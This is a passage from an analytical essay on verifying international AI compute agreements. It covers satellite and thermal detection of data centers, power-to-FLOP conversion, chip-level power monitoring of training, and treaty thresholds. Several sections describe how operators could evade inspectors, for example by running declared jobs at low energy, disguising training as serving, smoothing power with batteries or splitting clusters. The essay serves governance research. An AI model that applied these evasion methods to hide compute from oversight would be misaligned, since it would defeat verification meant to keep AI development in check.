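One building at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model gives these 14 fans a combined capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit document provides a check, because it states that the towers can handle 144,480 gallons of water a minute. By the industry's standard conversion, every 3 gallons a minute can carry away 4,396 watts, so

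cooling capacity = 144,480 / 3 × 4,396 W ≈ 212 MW

Total cooling capacity lies between IT power and facility power, so with a peak PUE of 1.2 it must be 1 to 1.2 times IT power. That puts the building's IT power at 175 to 210 MW and its facility power at 210 to 253 MW.

The method can't be relied on to match as closely as it did at Omaha. Product specifications suggest that the true cooling capacity could be twice or half the model's figure, depending on how the owner runs the equipment. Actual errors seem to be smaller. Where Epoch AI had another estimate, such as one based on the number of chips, the model's results were between 77 and 118 percent of it. But Epoch AI had adjusted the model to fit these other estimates, so the comparison is not an independent test. Further analysis suggests that an estimate of IT power is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80 percent of the time.

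Even a factor of 1.4 would let an operator hide a lot of capacity. If an operator declared 150 MW of IT power but installed 200 MW, the fans alone could not reliably show the difference. The method also measures only installed capacity, because a still image does not show how fast the fans are turning.

Misidentifying the type of cooler can cause a much larger error. When Epoch AI first analysed Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, it mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW. The analysts caught the mistake because that figure was unrealistic for a building of its size, but they might have missed one that gave a believable figure.

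Epoch AI reduces these errors by combining sources. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, it had six estimates of facility power, ranging from 139 to 190 MW per building, and settled on 147 MW. Some of the six came from direct reports of the site's capacity. Using such reports is sensible when the companies have no reason to mislead anyone, but an inspector checking a suspected violator could not give them as much weight.

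### Two sites checked against the record

The Federation of American Scientists checked company statements against satellite images of a data center under construction in Ajman, United Arab Emirates. Khazna, the developer, announced in October 2024 that it had broken ground on the 100 MW site. A Sentinel-2 image from the day before the announcement shows the outline of the site and disturbed earth, so the claim was accurate.

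On April 21, 2025, Khazna reported that the "steel structures" were complete. The satellite images don't fit the usual meaning of those words. The study compares the claim with an image from April 3, in which part of the foundation is still bare ground. That image can't quite disprove the claim because it was taken 18 days earlier, but later images are stronger evidence against it. In May and June, builders were still covering the foundations with what look like concrete slabs, and the metal frame was only nearing completion in August. The author acknowledges that the images can't settle what Khazna meant by "steel structures".

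Khazna's dates were also optimistic. It first said the data center would be operating by the third quarter of 2025, then moved completion of the initial phase to December 2026. The images fit the later date much better.

The study's other case is Colossus, the data center that Elon Musk's company xAI runs in Memphis, Tennessee. According to the study, xAI had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, but photographs from spring 2025 showed 35. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines and got approval for 15 permanent ones. A satellite image from October 2025 shows 12 turbines.

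Colossus is the study's best example of catching a breach from above. The photographs that exposed the breach came from a flight commissioned to look at the site. Everyone involved already knew the address, and nobody closed the airspace. A suspected government could refuse to let a plane in, but the author thinks a satellite could have counted the turbines just as well.

Substations gave a rough idea of how much power Colossus could draw. The local utility had marked two on a satellite image and published their capacities, 8 MW and 150 MW. A third looked about as large as the 150 MW one, so the author inferred the same capacity, and the utility later announced another 150 MW. This worked because the utility had published the capacity of a similar substation. The estimate from cooling equipment didn't need a figure from the utility, but it ranged from 200 to 500 MW, and the published capacity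 was 300 MW.

Neither case shows whether images can find a secret data center, because both companies had publicized their sites. Khazna also exaggerated its progress, whereas a government breaking an agreement would want to hide what it was building.

### The objection that chips are indoors

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who research computing and AI policy, argued in late 2024 that satellite images are of limited use for tracking computing power because analysts can't easily tell from them how many chips a building holds, what type they are or how much power they use. The Federation of American Scientists agrees that the images can't show chips, but says analysts can still use them to independently verify construction and outdoor equipment, and to roughly estimate capacity.

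The reply is convincing for construction, but an agreement that limits chips needs the information that Heim and Pilz say is missing. For example, in an Epoch AI entry quoted in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, analysts observed that a site's turbines looked connected and that there was little construction around them. From this and earlier tweets by Musk, they concluded that 110,000 Nvidia chips were operating. The image is evidence that the site was running, but the number of chips presumably came from the tweets.

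Images are also poor evidence of who uses a data center. AI companies often rent computing from the owner of the building, and Epoch AI notes that the arrangements for particular sites are often secret. An inspector who found a data center could not tell from outside whether to count its computing toward a given developer's total.

### Seeing the heat from orbit

An ordinary satellite camera records reflected sunlight, so a finished data center can look much the same whether it is running or idle. A thermal camera records infrared from warm surfaces, which should show whether the center is running. On March 30, 2026, the British company SatVu launched HotSat-2, a thermal satellite with pixels as small as 3.5 meters.

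SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion*, written for investors, claims that thermal satellite images give "objective, timestamped proof" that a facility has begun operating, often days or weeks before any announcement. SatVu also says its monitoring works regardless of weather, which is doubtful because thick cloud blocks thermal infrared. SatVu sells these images, so an inspector would want them tested independently on sites whose operating dates are known.

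The basic idea of looking for heat is sound. A site of 10,000 H100-equivalents gives off about 10 MW of heat from a building of about 2,000 square meters. That is 5,000 watts per square meter, about five times the strength of midday sunlight. Fans carry most of this heat away in air or water vapor, so the roof doesn't get nearly as hot as the figure suggests, but parts of the cooling system should stand out in thermal images, especially at night. Epoch AI already uses thermal images from drones to help determine when data centers are operating.

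Thermal images taken from orbit are much coarser. Even one of the large fans at Omaha would be less than two pixels wide in an image with 3.5-meter pixels. An analyst might see that a row of towers was warm but would need a sharper visible-light image to count the fans.

Heat also doesn't show what the computers are doing. To demonstrate its technology, SatVu (2025) released a thermal image of a bitcoin mining company's large data center in Rockdale, Texas. A thermal image alone could not reliably distinguish such a site from an AI data center that draws the same power. Thermal images are most useful for checking a building that is supposed to be shut down, where any large source of heat would need an explanation.

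### How small a site can images reveal?

A person can examine a few hundred buildings, but searching a whole country would require software. In 2025 Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, published a classifier that tries to recognize data centers in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every site in its sample with a power capacity above 10 MW but missed all four smaller ones (3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW).

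Koopmanschap and Barten conclude from this that satellites reliably detect sites above 10 MW and may fail below that. But the largest site the classifier missed was 3.2 MW, and the sample contained no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW. The real limit could therefore be anywhere from 3.2 MW up to the size of the smallest site the classifier detected.

The perfect score above 10 MW is also hard to interpret, because Koopmanschap and Barten do not say how many sites it covers. Suppose a classifier finds all n sites in a test. The lowest true detection rate that would still produce this result at least 5 percent of the time is

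0.05^(1/n)

If a classifier finds all 10 sites in a test, we can be 95 percent confident that it detects at least 74 percent of such sites. With 30 sites, the figure rises to 90 percent. A classifier that misses one large data center in four could therefore have got a perfect score on the 10-site test by luck. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that their limit rests on a single analysis.

They support it with evidence about cooling equipment, which changes as sites get smaller. The table summarizes their analysis for four site sizes, assuming nobody is trying to hide the site. It uses their round figure of 1 kilowatt per H100-equivalent, somewhat lower than the 1.3 kilowatts implied by Epoch AI's data.

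| Size (H100-equivalents) | Steady power | Cooling equipment outside | Where similar equipment is common | Can satellites find it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | As for 10,000, but much more of it | Very large industrial sites | Yes |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Tall cooling towers on the ground, or a large water-cooled chiller plant | Much larger buildings | Mostly |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers on the roof or on a pad | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, mid-size offices | Only with difficulty |
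| 100 | 100 kW | A few condensers beside a 12-meter container | Ordinary commercial buildings, 43% of which have packaged air conditioning in the United States | No |

The limit of about 10 MW makes sense because cooling towers of this kind are economical only above 5 to 10 MW. They also look unusual on a small building. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, but only 3 percent of smaller ones do.

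Three percent of a million smaller buildings would still be 30,000 with a cooling tower, so a searcher could not treat every tower as suspicious. Equipment size helps narrow the search, because many of those buildings have only a compact rooftop unit, but a tower is still only a reason to look more closely and doesn't prove that a building is a data center.

Better chips will also make the limit less useful, because it limits power rather than computing. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* projects that the site will have 904,000 H100-equivalents on 395 MW of IT power by the third quarter of 2028. At that ratio, 10 MW would support about 23,000 H100-equivalents instead of 10,000.

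### What electricity records can add

Most commercial buildings use much more electricity by day than at night, but a data center's use is nearly constant. An investigator with access to a utility's records could therefore look for large, steady loads and rule out the ones with a known explanation. This could reveal a data center inside a building that looks ordinary from above.

Several other kinds of electricity customer have records similar to an AI data center's. In 2023, Pilz and Heim estimated that the world had 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW, and warned that this was probably an undercount. Koopmanschap and Barten note that smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants and large hospital campuses can also draw 10 MW around the clock. Cryptocurrency mines are the closest match. The mines in the US government's count average 75 MW, and the largest use up to 500 MW, so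 a secret cluster drawing 130 MW would not stand out by size.

At 10 MW and above, a cooperative utility could probably still account for every steady load, because it has to plan its network around such large customers. This gets harder at 1 MW, where a data center can be confused with other customers, such as hotels, cold-storage warehouses, telephone exchanges and heavily refrigerated supermarkets. At 100 kW it is hopeless, because the United States alone has millions of commercial customers of roughly that size.

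The need for cooperation is a more serious weakness. If a government runs the data center, it may also control the utility and could withhold or alter the records. Electricity records would then have the same flaw as the production figures that governments report under the ozone treaty.

A data center that generates its own power may not appear in the utility's records. An investigator couldn't treat that absence as a sign of guilt, because lawful operators also generate their own power. Koopmanschap and Barten note that policies encouraging data centers to do so may make it normal. On-site generation does provide other evidence. Gas turbines stand outdoors and can be counted from above, as at Colossus. They also need a steady supply of fuel, which the gas company would normally record. But if the government controls the fuel supplier as well as the utility, the fuel records are no more trustworthy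 than the utility's.

### Confirming a site and searching for one

When Epoch AI maps a data center, it usually starts with a lead. For example, its analysts learned about Amazon data centers in Mississippi from *The New York Times* and read that some were in Madison County. They searched images of the county for freshly cleared land and found some large buildings, which they recognized because they resembled an Amazon site in Indiana. Without that lead, they would have had no particular reason to search there.

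People searching for one data center sometimes find others by accident. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data center in an Ohio business park, they came across new Amazon and Microsoft sites, though they already expected to find data centers there. The Federation of American Scientists concludes that satellite images are not well suited to finding data centers from scratch, partly because even a very large building may look too generic to identify.

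False alarms make a national search much harder than checking one address. Suppose a country has one hidden data center among a million buildings large enough to consider. A classifier that wrongly flags only one ordinary building in a thousand would still produce about 1,000 false alarms. Koopmanschap and Barten do not report how often Clymer's classifier raises false alarms, so his test can't show how many buildings a national search would flag.

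A second source of evidence could shorten the list. If electricity records wrongly matched one ordinary building in a hundred, and their errors were independent of the classifier's, only about 10 of the 1,000 would remain, few enough for inspectors to visit. Koopmanschap and Barten treat the two sources as independent, but this is too optimistic. A cold-storage warehouse has both prominent cooling equipment and a steady electricity load, so a building that one method wrongly flags is more likely than average to be wrongly flagged by the other.

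Images of a whole country are also expensive. The Federation of American Scientists gives commercial prices of about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer. At the lowest price, covering 10 million square kilometers once would cost $150 million. It would be cheaper to look for new buildings in the free Sentinel-2 images and then buy sharp images of the likely ones. If 10,000 buildings each needed a $1,000 image, the images would cost $10 million. However, this method would miss data centers in existing buildings, where the study says smaller ones may be. Governments with their own satellites may have better images, but they would still have to sort through the candidates.

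Epoch AI now estimates that its database covers 45 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent interval of 30 to 78 percent. That share is a poor measure of how well a search would work, because Epoch AI has not tried to find everything. It leaves out most data centers that opened before 2024 and concentrates on the largest ones. But it warns that it will miss some obscure sites altogether, and that the many data centers below 100 MW could together hold a significant amount of computing.

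All these methods work less well against an operator who is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think that concealing 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult, but they cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000, and they acknowledge that this part of their analysis is very uncertain. An operator would have to disguise the building, its heat and its power supply together, because any one of them could reveal the site. Nobody has published a test of how well investigators can find a data center when its operator makes a serious attempt to hide it.

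Instruments on the ground could help confirm a suspicion. Sensors near a building can pick up vibration or noise from its cooling equipment, and seismic sensors might detect underground activity. But like krypton-85 detectors, they work only at short range, so investigators need to know roughly where to put them.

The first clue to a hidden data center may therefore have to come from a person, such as an employee, a builder or a supplier. In China, foam makers talked to undercover buyers and reporters, but those investigators were looking because air measurements had already shown that something was wrong. An investigator looking for a secret data center would have no such warning, and a smaller site would employ fewer people who might talk.

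## Can power draw show how much computing a known site has done, and for what?

Investigators can roughly estimate a known data center's computing from its power draw. A site that draws 130 MW could do about 2 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days if it trained models on H100s, though half or twice that amount would also fit the reading. Investigators couldn't tell from the total whether the operator had trained a forbidden model. In experiments published in autumn 2026, researchers using meters attached to the chips could usually tell training from other work, but inspectors can install such meters only if the host lets them in.

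### From megawatts to FLOP

The conversion runs as follows:

- IT power = 130 MW / 1.3 = 100 MW
- number of chips = 100 MW / 1.3 kW ≈ 77,000
- rate = 77,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 3.1 × 10^19 FLOP per second
- 90-day total = 3.1 × 10^19 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP

One 1.3 is the ratio of facility power to IT power, and the other is the number of kilowatts each H100 needs, including its share of the servers and network. An H100 alone draws up to 700 watts. Epoch AI multiplies chip power by 1.74 when it lacks server data, which would give 1.2 kW per H100, while CoreWeave's figures gave 1.47 kW. The 0.4 is utilization, the share of a chip's top speed that a job achieves.

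This assumes the site draws 130 MW at full load. If 130 MW is its average draw, the figure is also consistent with the secret cluster of 100,000 H100s described earlier, running at 70 percent of its power capacity.

Other inputs can be much further off. The table changes one at a time.

| Input | Range | 90-day total (10^26 FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| IT power, estimated from cooling equipment | 71 to 140 MW | 1.7 to 3.3 |
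| Power per H100-equivalent | 1.47 to 0.44 kW | 2.1 to 7.1 |
| Utilization | 1 to 90% | 0.06 to 5.4 |

The 0.44 kW figure is the projected need of Google's Omaha site in 2028, with newer chips. Epoch AI usually infers a site's chip type from what its owner was buying about three months before the site opened. A government that hid its purchases would leave no such record.

The utilization range comes from *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), which puts utilization anywhere from below 1 percent to about 90 percent, depending on the type of work, the hardware and the programming. The calculation uses the H100's speed in 16-bit arithmetic, but Epoch AI believes most frontier training runs now use 8-bit numbers, which the chip can process twice as fast.

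An analyst who knew that the site was training models could narrow these ranges. Suppose the analyst knew the utilization and the power per chip each to within a factor of 1.5, and the IT power to within 1.4. If the errors are independent, the combined factor is

e^√[(ln 1.4)² + (ln 1.5)² + (ln 1.5)²] ≈ 1.9

so the total would lie between about 1.2 × 10^26 and 4.7 × 10^26 FLOP.

### How long would one forbidden run take?

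Even an exact total of the site's computing would be weak evidence of what the computing was for. The lowest proposed limit on a single training run is 10^24 FLOP, which this site could perform in about nine hours.

| Size of training run (FLOP) | Time on the whole site | Share of the site's 90-day total |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 9 hours | 0.4% |
| 10^25 | 3.8 days | 4% |
| 10^26 | 38 days | 42% |
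| 10^27 | 376 days | 418% |

An operator could serve chatbot users for all but nine hours of the quarter, use those nine hours for a forbidden run, and change the total too little for any analyst to notice. It could also spread the run over the 90 days by using 0.4 percent of the chips.

Capacity is more useful for ruling out very large runs. In 16-bit arithmetic, 77,000 H100s could do at most 6 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, so they could not finish a run of 10^27 FLOP in that time. But Scher and Thiergart warn that distributed training could let several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each share one large run. An inspector would then have to add up the capacity of all the sites that might be cooperating.

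### A conversion that goes out of date

A megawatt supports more computing each year, so converting a site's power draw into computing requires a different conversion factor for each year. Atmospheric scientists could use the same factor for CFC-11 in 2002 and 2017 because a tonne adds the same amount to the air whenever someone releases it.

Epoch AI's estimates imply that OpenAI's computing per watt rose 1.9-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, or about 1.4-fold a year. At that rate, a site limited to 130 MW could do more than five times as much computing after five years. If efficiency rose 1.6-fold a year, the site could do ten times as much.

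An operator could also replace the chips without changing the fans, the substation or anything else outside. With chips as efficient as those planned for Omaha, a 10^24 run would take three hours instead of nine.

### Why a meter on the chip doesn't settle it

A meter inside the building would avoid the errors of estimating power from fans. But even on a single chip, energy doesn't convert to operations at a fixed rate. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured this on Nvidia A100s, the generation before the H100. The energy per operation ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), a 25-fold difference. Most of the difference comes from the number format. The values being processed change the energy by a factor of about 1.9, because a circuit uses energy when its bits switch, and multiplying zeros switches few of them.

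An operator can exploit this range to hide work. Suppose it declares a job in 16-bit arithmetic, which could honestly cost anything from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules per operation. It runs the job at the cheap end. The inspector has to accept a reading at the expensive end, so the operator can spend the difference on something else. The hidden work has to fit within two limits:

- hidden operations ≤ spare energy / energy per hidden operation
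- hidden operations ≤ spare chip time × speed of the hidden work

More declared work frees more energy for hidden work but leaves less time for it. In the worst case, the energy and time limits meet when the declared job takes 42 percent of the chip's time. Hidden work in 8-bit arithmetic runs twice as fast as in 16-bit, so in the other 58 percent it could reach 0.58 × 2 = 1.16 times the chip's entire 16-bit capacity.

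That figure is pessimistic because it assumes that the hidden operations use only as much energy as multiplying zeros, which would be useless, and that one schedule can minimize every part of the energy use at once. But the group did build a working attack. Its cheating run used the same total energy as an honest run while doing extra work equal to 41 percent of the chip's capacity.

In theory, inspectors could cut the bound further, from 1.16 to 0.34, by re-running the declared job on their own chips to measure how much energy it really uses. This works only if they can also observe the clock speed of the operator's chip, because the chip's voltage changes with its clock speed. No method for observing it is ready to deploy, and without one, re-running the job leaves the bound at about 1.

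Kimpson and colleagues reduce the fraction that could be hidden to 0.059 by also assuming that the hidden work uses as much energy as the two parts of a real language model they measured, and that the chip is never both idle and cold. If that fraction applied to the 130 MW site, the operator could still hide about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, enough for 35 runs of 10^24 FLOP each. This is only an illustration, because the measurements are for single A100s and come from the chip's own energy counter, not from an outside meter.

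### Does training look different from serving users?

The pattern of a chip's power use over time is better evidence of what it is doing than the total. In each training step, the chip runs the model forwards on some data, works backwards to calculate how each of the model's internal numbers (its weights) should change, then updates them. The update mostly moves data in and out of memory, so power use dips briefly. A chip serving users only runs the model forwards, without updating the weights.

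For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their software sorted the recordings into training, serving and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data.

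They then tried to disguise training as serving in four ways. Software trained on any three of the disguises detected the fourth at least 99 percent of the time, with one exception. In that disguise, the operator trained only a small add-on to the model and mixed the updates with ordinary serving, and the software detected it 48 to 88 percent of the time, depending on the model. Adding a rule that looks for the dip raised the figure to at least 98 percent, but the researchers devised the rule for this disguise, so a new disguise might still go undetected. The four methods also slowed training by 28 to 69 percent compared with ordinary full training.

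Another approach is to look for anything that doesn't match the declared work. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) recorded the current drawn by an H200 while it served a small model or sat idle, and trained a detector on those recordings alone. The detector flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second windows that contained hidden training. When run continuously, it caught all 188 episodes of training inserted between periods of serving, typically within three seconds.

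The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but if all 77,000 chips at the 130 MW site triggered false alarms that often, inspectors would get about 210,000 a day. They would have to monitor a sample of the chips, or respond only when many chips triggered alarms at once.

The reference recordings are a more serious weakness, because inspectors have to make them on the operator's chips. Kimpson set the alarm threshold using 340 windows of honest work. Adding 18 windows of training raised the threshold enough that one kind of hidden training went completely undetected. The monitor still raised no alarms during declared work and still caught undisguised training, so it would have passed a simple test.

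### Reading the rhythm of a whole site

Putting a probe on every chip would be a huge undertaking, but large training runs may be detectable from the site's main power supply. During training, thousands of chips compute, exchange results and compute again in step, so the site's power rises and falls about once a second. Serving users has no steady rhythm because requests arrive at irregular times.

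*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents software that follows this rhythm as it speeds up and slows down. In simulations, the software detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with false alarms in 1 percent of windows without a large run. The meter must take at least two readings a second and average each one over no more than half a second. Utility records that give one total every 15 minutes or hour would not show the rhythm.

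The most effective disguise in these simulations was varying the amount of work in each step. It hid training in up to 73 percent of five-minute windows, but the software still detected 75 percent of runs disguised this way within six hours and 87 percent within a day. In a test with a very small model, the disguise required 93 percent more computing to reach the same result. With that much extra computing, a 10^24 run at the 130 MW site would take about 17 hours instead of nine.

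Small runs are harder to catch. The simulated site always has four minor training runs in the background, each using 1.25 percent of the power for AI work, and the software's alarm threshold allows for them. A run using 1.25 percent of the chips at the 130 MW site would reach 10^24 FLOP, the lowest proposed limit, in about 30 days. The software could treat such a run as normal.

An operator could also install batteries that charge and discharge in time with the training steps, so that the main meter shows a flat load. Data centers may install such equipment anyway to protect the grid, so its presence would not prove that an operator was hiding training. Inspectors could put a meter between the batteries and the chips. Some lawful work, such as processing a large batch of documents, may draw power in a similar pattern to training and cause false alarms.

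Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that classifying work by its power use was "likely difficult" against a government determined to cheat. The newer results are more encouraging, but they come from single chips or simulations. Nobody has published a test on a working data center whose operator was trying to evade detection.

### Matching the meters to the declared work

Baker and colleagues propose "compute accounting", which uses power readings to check an operator's declarations. The operator declares every job, including its code, data and results. Inspectors re-run randomly chosen parts on a small cluster that both sides guard, to check that the job produces what the operator claims. They then calculate how many chip-hours the declared jobs should have taken and compare this with the number of chip-hours recorded by meters on the servers. In the simplest version,

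chip-hours accounted for = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × utilization)

Suppose the 130 MW site ran all its chips for 90 days, or 166 million chip-hours, and honestly declared 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP. At 40 percent utilization, the declared work accounts for every chip-hour. But the inspectors don't know the true utilization, so they have to assume the operator worked about as efficiently as possible. Otherwise a cheat could blame missing hours on bad programming. If they assume 45 percent, 18 million chip-hours are unaccounted for, enough for 26 runs of 10^24 FLOP. An honest operator with slightly inefficient software would look the same as one hiding those runs. Baker and colleagues suggest offering less skilled operators technical help, which would reduce the problem but not remove it.

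A second version estimates the number of operations from the energy used. The A100 measurements suggest that this would work poorly on its own, because an operator can change how much energy each operation uses. A third version checks whether each chip's power pattern matches a declared job, as Kimpson did on one H200. That experiment used one small model, but a commercial site might run many models, and inspectors would need a trustworthy recording of each.

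Re-running parts of a job could also fail to catch an operator who writes code that loads answers computed earlier, or who pads a job with pointless operations to account for more chip-hours. Inspectors could examine the code and data for such tricks, but Baker and colleagues list reliable tests for them as an unsolved problem. Engineers still need to build the guarded clusters and tamper-proof server cases, and to design suitable meters or identify existing ones.

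The proposal is meant for work that uses thousands of chips for several months. For comparison, 5,000 H100s training for two months at 40 percent utilization would perform about 10^25 FLOP. Catching a single 10^24 FLOP run at the 130 MW site would require accounting for the site's chip-hours to within 0.4 percent.

Unlike air sampling, these checks all need the host's consent. The probes have to be next to the chips, and Gargiulo and Kulp think a regulator would probably need to monitor the probes on site continuously. The host must also declare its work and let inspectors re-run some of it. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical inspections can often substitute for technology that doesn't exist yet, but inspections need even more access.

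If a host refuses access, inspectors at least know that it has refused. Baker and colleagues point out that an agreement could treat refusal as a breach, and that inspectors could presume a violation, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation. That would put pressure on a government over a known site, but it would not help inspectors with a site that nobody has declared or found.

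## Which stage should an AI agreement count if outsiders are to check it?

Outsiders without permission to enter a country can check its installed AI chips better than its chip production or its use of computing, because they can see large data centers from above. But this works only if the limit is so high that breaking it would take tens of thousands of chips. The lowest proposed ban covers training runs above 10^24 FLOP. About 320 H100s could reach that in 90 days, and nobody could pick out a site that small from orbit. Enforcing that ban would require inspectors inside chip factories and data centers, and the governments being checked would have to agree to let them in.

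### Three places to count

The ozone treaty limits production, but scientists detected the violation at a later stage, from gas that had escaped into the atmosphere. AI computing leaves no such worldwide trace, so outsiders would have to look for local signs of whichever stage an agreement limits.

| | Chips manufactured | Chips installed | Computing used |
|---|---|---|---|
| What outsiders can observe without permission | Chip factories, company accounts, customs records | Buildings, cooling equipment, substations, heat | Whether a known site is running, and roughly how much it could compute |
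| Main blind spot | Chips made before the agreement or diverted after leaving the factory | Small or disguised sites, and work split between many sites | What the computing was for |
| What the host must declare | Each factory's output and where it went | The location and number of chips | Every large job, with its code and data |

Counting chips at the factory is attractive because there are so few factories. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) draft a treaty, led by the United States and China, to stop anyone from building AI much smarter than humans. They think only two or three plants can run the TSMC process used to make most AI chips. Monitoring these plants would resemble China's inspections of carbon tetrachloride producers.

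Outsiders can see a chip factory but can't count the chips that leave it. Under a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors could stand at the gates of former missile plants and weigh or X-ray any vehicle large enough to carry a missile. A chip fits in any vehicle, and inspectors can't tell from its packaging what it can do. Scher and colleagues therefore propose that monitors follow each chip from fabrication through packaging, testing and assembly, which requires access at every step.

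Much of that access would have to come from Taiwan, where TSMC is based and which China does not recognize as a state. Scher and colleagues cite nuclear inspections as a precedent. Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it accepts international inspections under a three-way agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

The draft would stop production at any factory whose chips monitors could not track. Koopmanschap and Barten think this would work today but would get harder if violators came to need fewer or simpler chips, which a secret factory might be able to make. Even then, they expect such a factory to be easier to find than the data centers it supplied.

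Factory monitoring does not cover chips that already exist. Those chips would still matter even if new ones soon outnumbered them, because, as Scher and colleagues rightly argue, the danger depends on how many chips are unmonitored, not on their share of the total. For example, 100,000 hidden H100s can complete the same training run whether they make up 1 percent of the world's stock or 0.1 percent.

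A limit on installed chips is the simplest kind to verify. Baker and colleagues point out that if an agreement caps only the computing capacity each party owns, nobody needs to know what the chips are used for. Each party declares its clusters, and the others look for undeclared ones.

Customs records can help with that search. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024), an early survey of ten methods, suggests comparing a country's imports of AI hardware with what its declared sites need. This is a chip balance for one country, and its advantage over the world balance is that the exporting countries keep their own records. But it fails if the country makes its own chips or smuggles them in.

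Four of the other methods in the survey also need no consent from the suspect: satellite and aerial sensing, energy monitoring, financial intelligence and whistleblowers. Wasil and colleagues describe how to evade each one. A government could bury a data center and pump its heat into a large body of water, or put it inside a power plant to mask its electricity use. It could buy equipment through shell companies and keep the staff small.

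Splitting up the chips may be easier than any of these. A cluster of 16 H100s draws about 21 kilowatts, so its power use would not stand out among ordinary commercial buildings. Scher and colleagues would leave clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents unmonitored, but they count chips in different places as one cluster if someone networks them to work together. Outsiders cannot see that network. A hundred such clusters could together reach 10^24 FLOP in about a week, if training over the links between them were efficient. Their draft agreement would also ban research on that kind of training.

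Most proposals want to limit the training of powerful models. Computing use is the stage closest to that, but it is also the hardest to check from outside. Wasil and colleagues expected that investigators could reasonably estimate a site's FLOP from its energy use, though perhaps only accurately enough to catch large violations. The later A100 measurements justify their caution. Checking what the computing was for requires meters beside the chips and a declaration of jobs from the operator.

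### How low can the limit go?

Koopmanschap and Barten found numerical limits in four proposals: the treaty by Scher and colleagues, and proposals by Ananthi Al Ramiah's group, Andrea Miotti's group, and the physicist Anthony Aguirre. The table converts their limits on training runs into the number of H100s a violator would need. At the 40 percent utilization assumed earlier, one H100 performs about 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP in 90 days.

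| Size of training run (FLOP) | Proposed rule | H100s needed to finish in 90 days | H100s needed to finish in a year | Could satellites find a site of that size? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | Monitoring (Scher) | 3 | 1 | No |
| 10^24 | Ban (Scher) | 320 | 80 | Almost certainly not |
| 10^25 | Ban (Al Ramiah), license (Miotti, Aguirre) | 3,200 | 800 | Doubtful |
| 10^27 | Ban (Miotti, Aguirre) | 320,000 | 80,000 | Yes, unless the operator disguises the smaller site well |

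These figures make checking by outsiders look easier than it is. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic and 50 percent utilization, which would cut every chip count by a factor of about 2.5.

Miotti and Aguirre also limit processing speed, which is easier to check because it is in effect a limit on installed chips. Miotti's maximum of 10^19 FLOP per second is the speed of about 10,000 H100s, close to the smallest site that satellites can usually find. A cluster that size would need about eight years to reach 10^27 FLOP, so if outsiders could rule out anything larger, they would not need to know what the chips were doing. Aguirre's maximum is ten times higher, and a cluster at that limit could reach the same total in about 290 days.

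The rules that require licensing or monitoring start at much smaller clusters. Scher and colleagues' rule starts at more than 16 H100s, Miotti's at about 100 and Aguirre's at about 1,000. A cooperative government can enforce these rules at home with sales records and inspections, but outsiders cannot check compliance from above.

Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how large a training run has to be before the model becomes dangerous. Their ban is slightly below the 3 × 10^24 FLOP used for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in 2025. They also want a margin for better algorithms, which they say cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, the abilities of a 10^27 FLOP model would require only 10^24 FLOP after

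ln(1,000) / ln(3) ≈ 6.3 years

The number of H100s needed to finish the computation in 90 days would drop from 320,000 to 320 over the same period. Satellites could easily detect a violation when governments signed the agreement, but would no longer be able to while it was still in force.

Koopmanschap and Barten therefore conclude that the search for hidden capacity would be the first part of an agreement to fail. When the limit falls, inspectors can still watch each declared chip, but hidden sites become too small to find. Two of the four proposals with numerical limits, Al Ramiah's and Aguirre's, include no method of finding hidden sites, so under them inspectors could supervise only the chips that governments chose to declare.

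Scher and colleagues would try to stop the decline by banning research on more efficient training. That might keep the limit meaningful for longer, but outsiders would find the ban even harder to check than a limit on chips. They acknowledge that a different kind of AI might be developed with only a few researchers and ordinary computers. They would rely mainly on interviews, whistleblowers and tracking where former AI researchers work.

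Governments could instead ban only what they can detect. In 1963 they banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, but not underground, where tests were difficult to detect. A similar AI agreement might ban only training runs above 10^27 FLOP. Outsiders could check it fairly well at first, but it would allow runs up to about 300 times as large as DeepSeek-V3's. Anyone who thinks models trained with that much computing could be catastrophic will consider the agreement useless, even if outsiders can verify it.

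### How much can satellites contribute?

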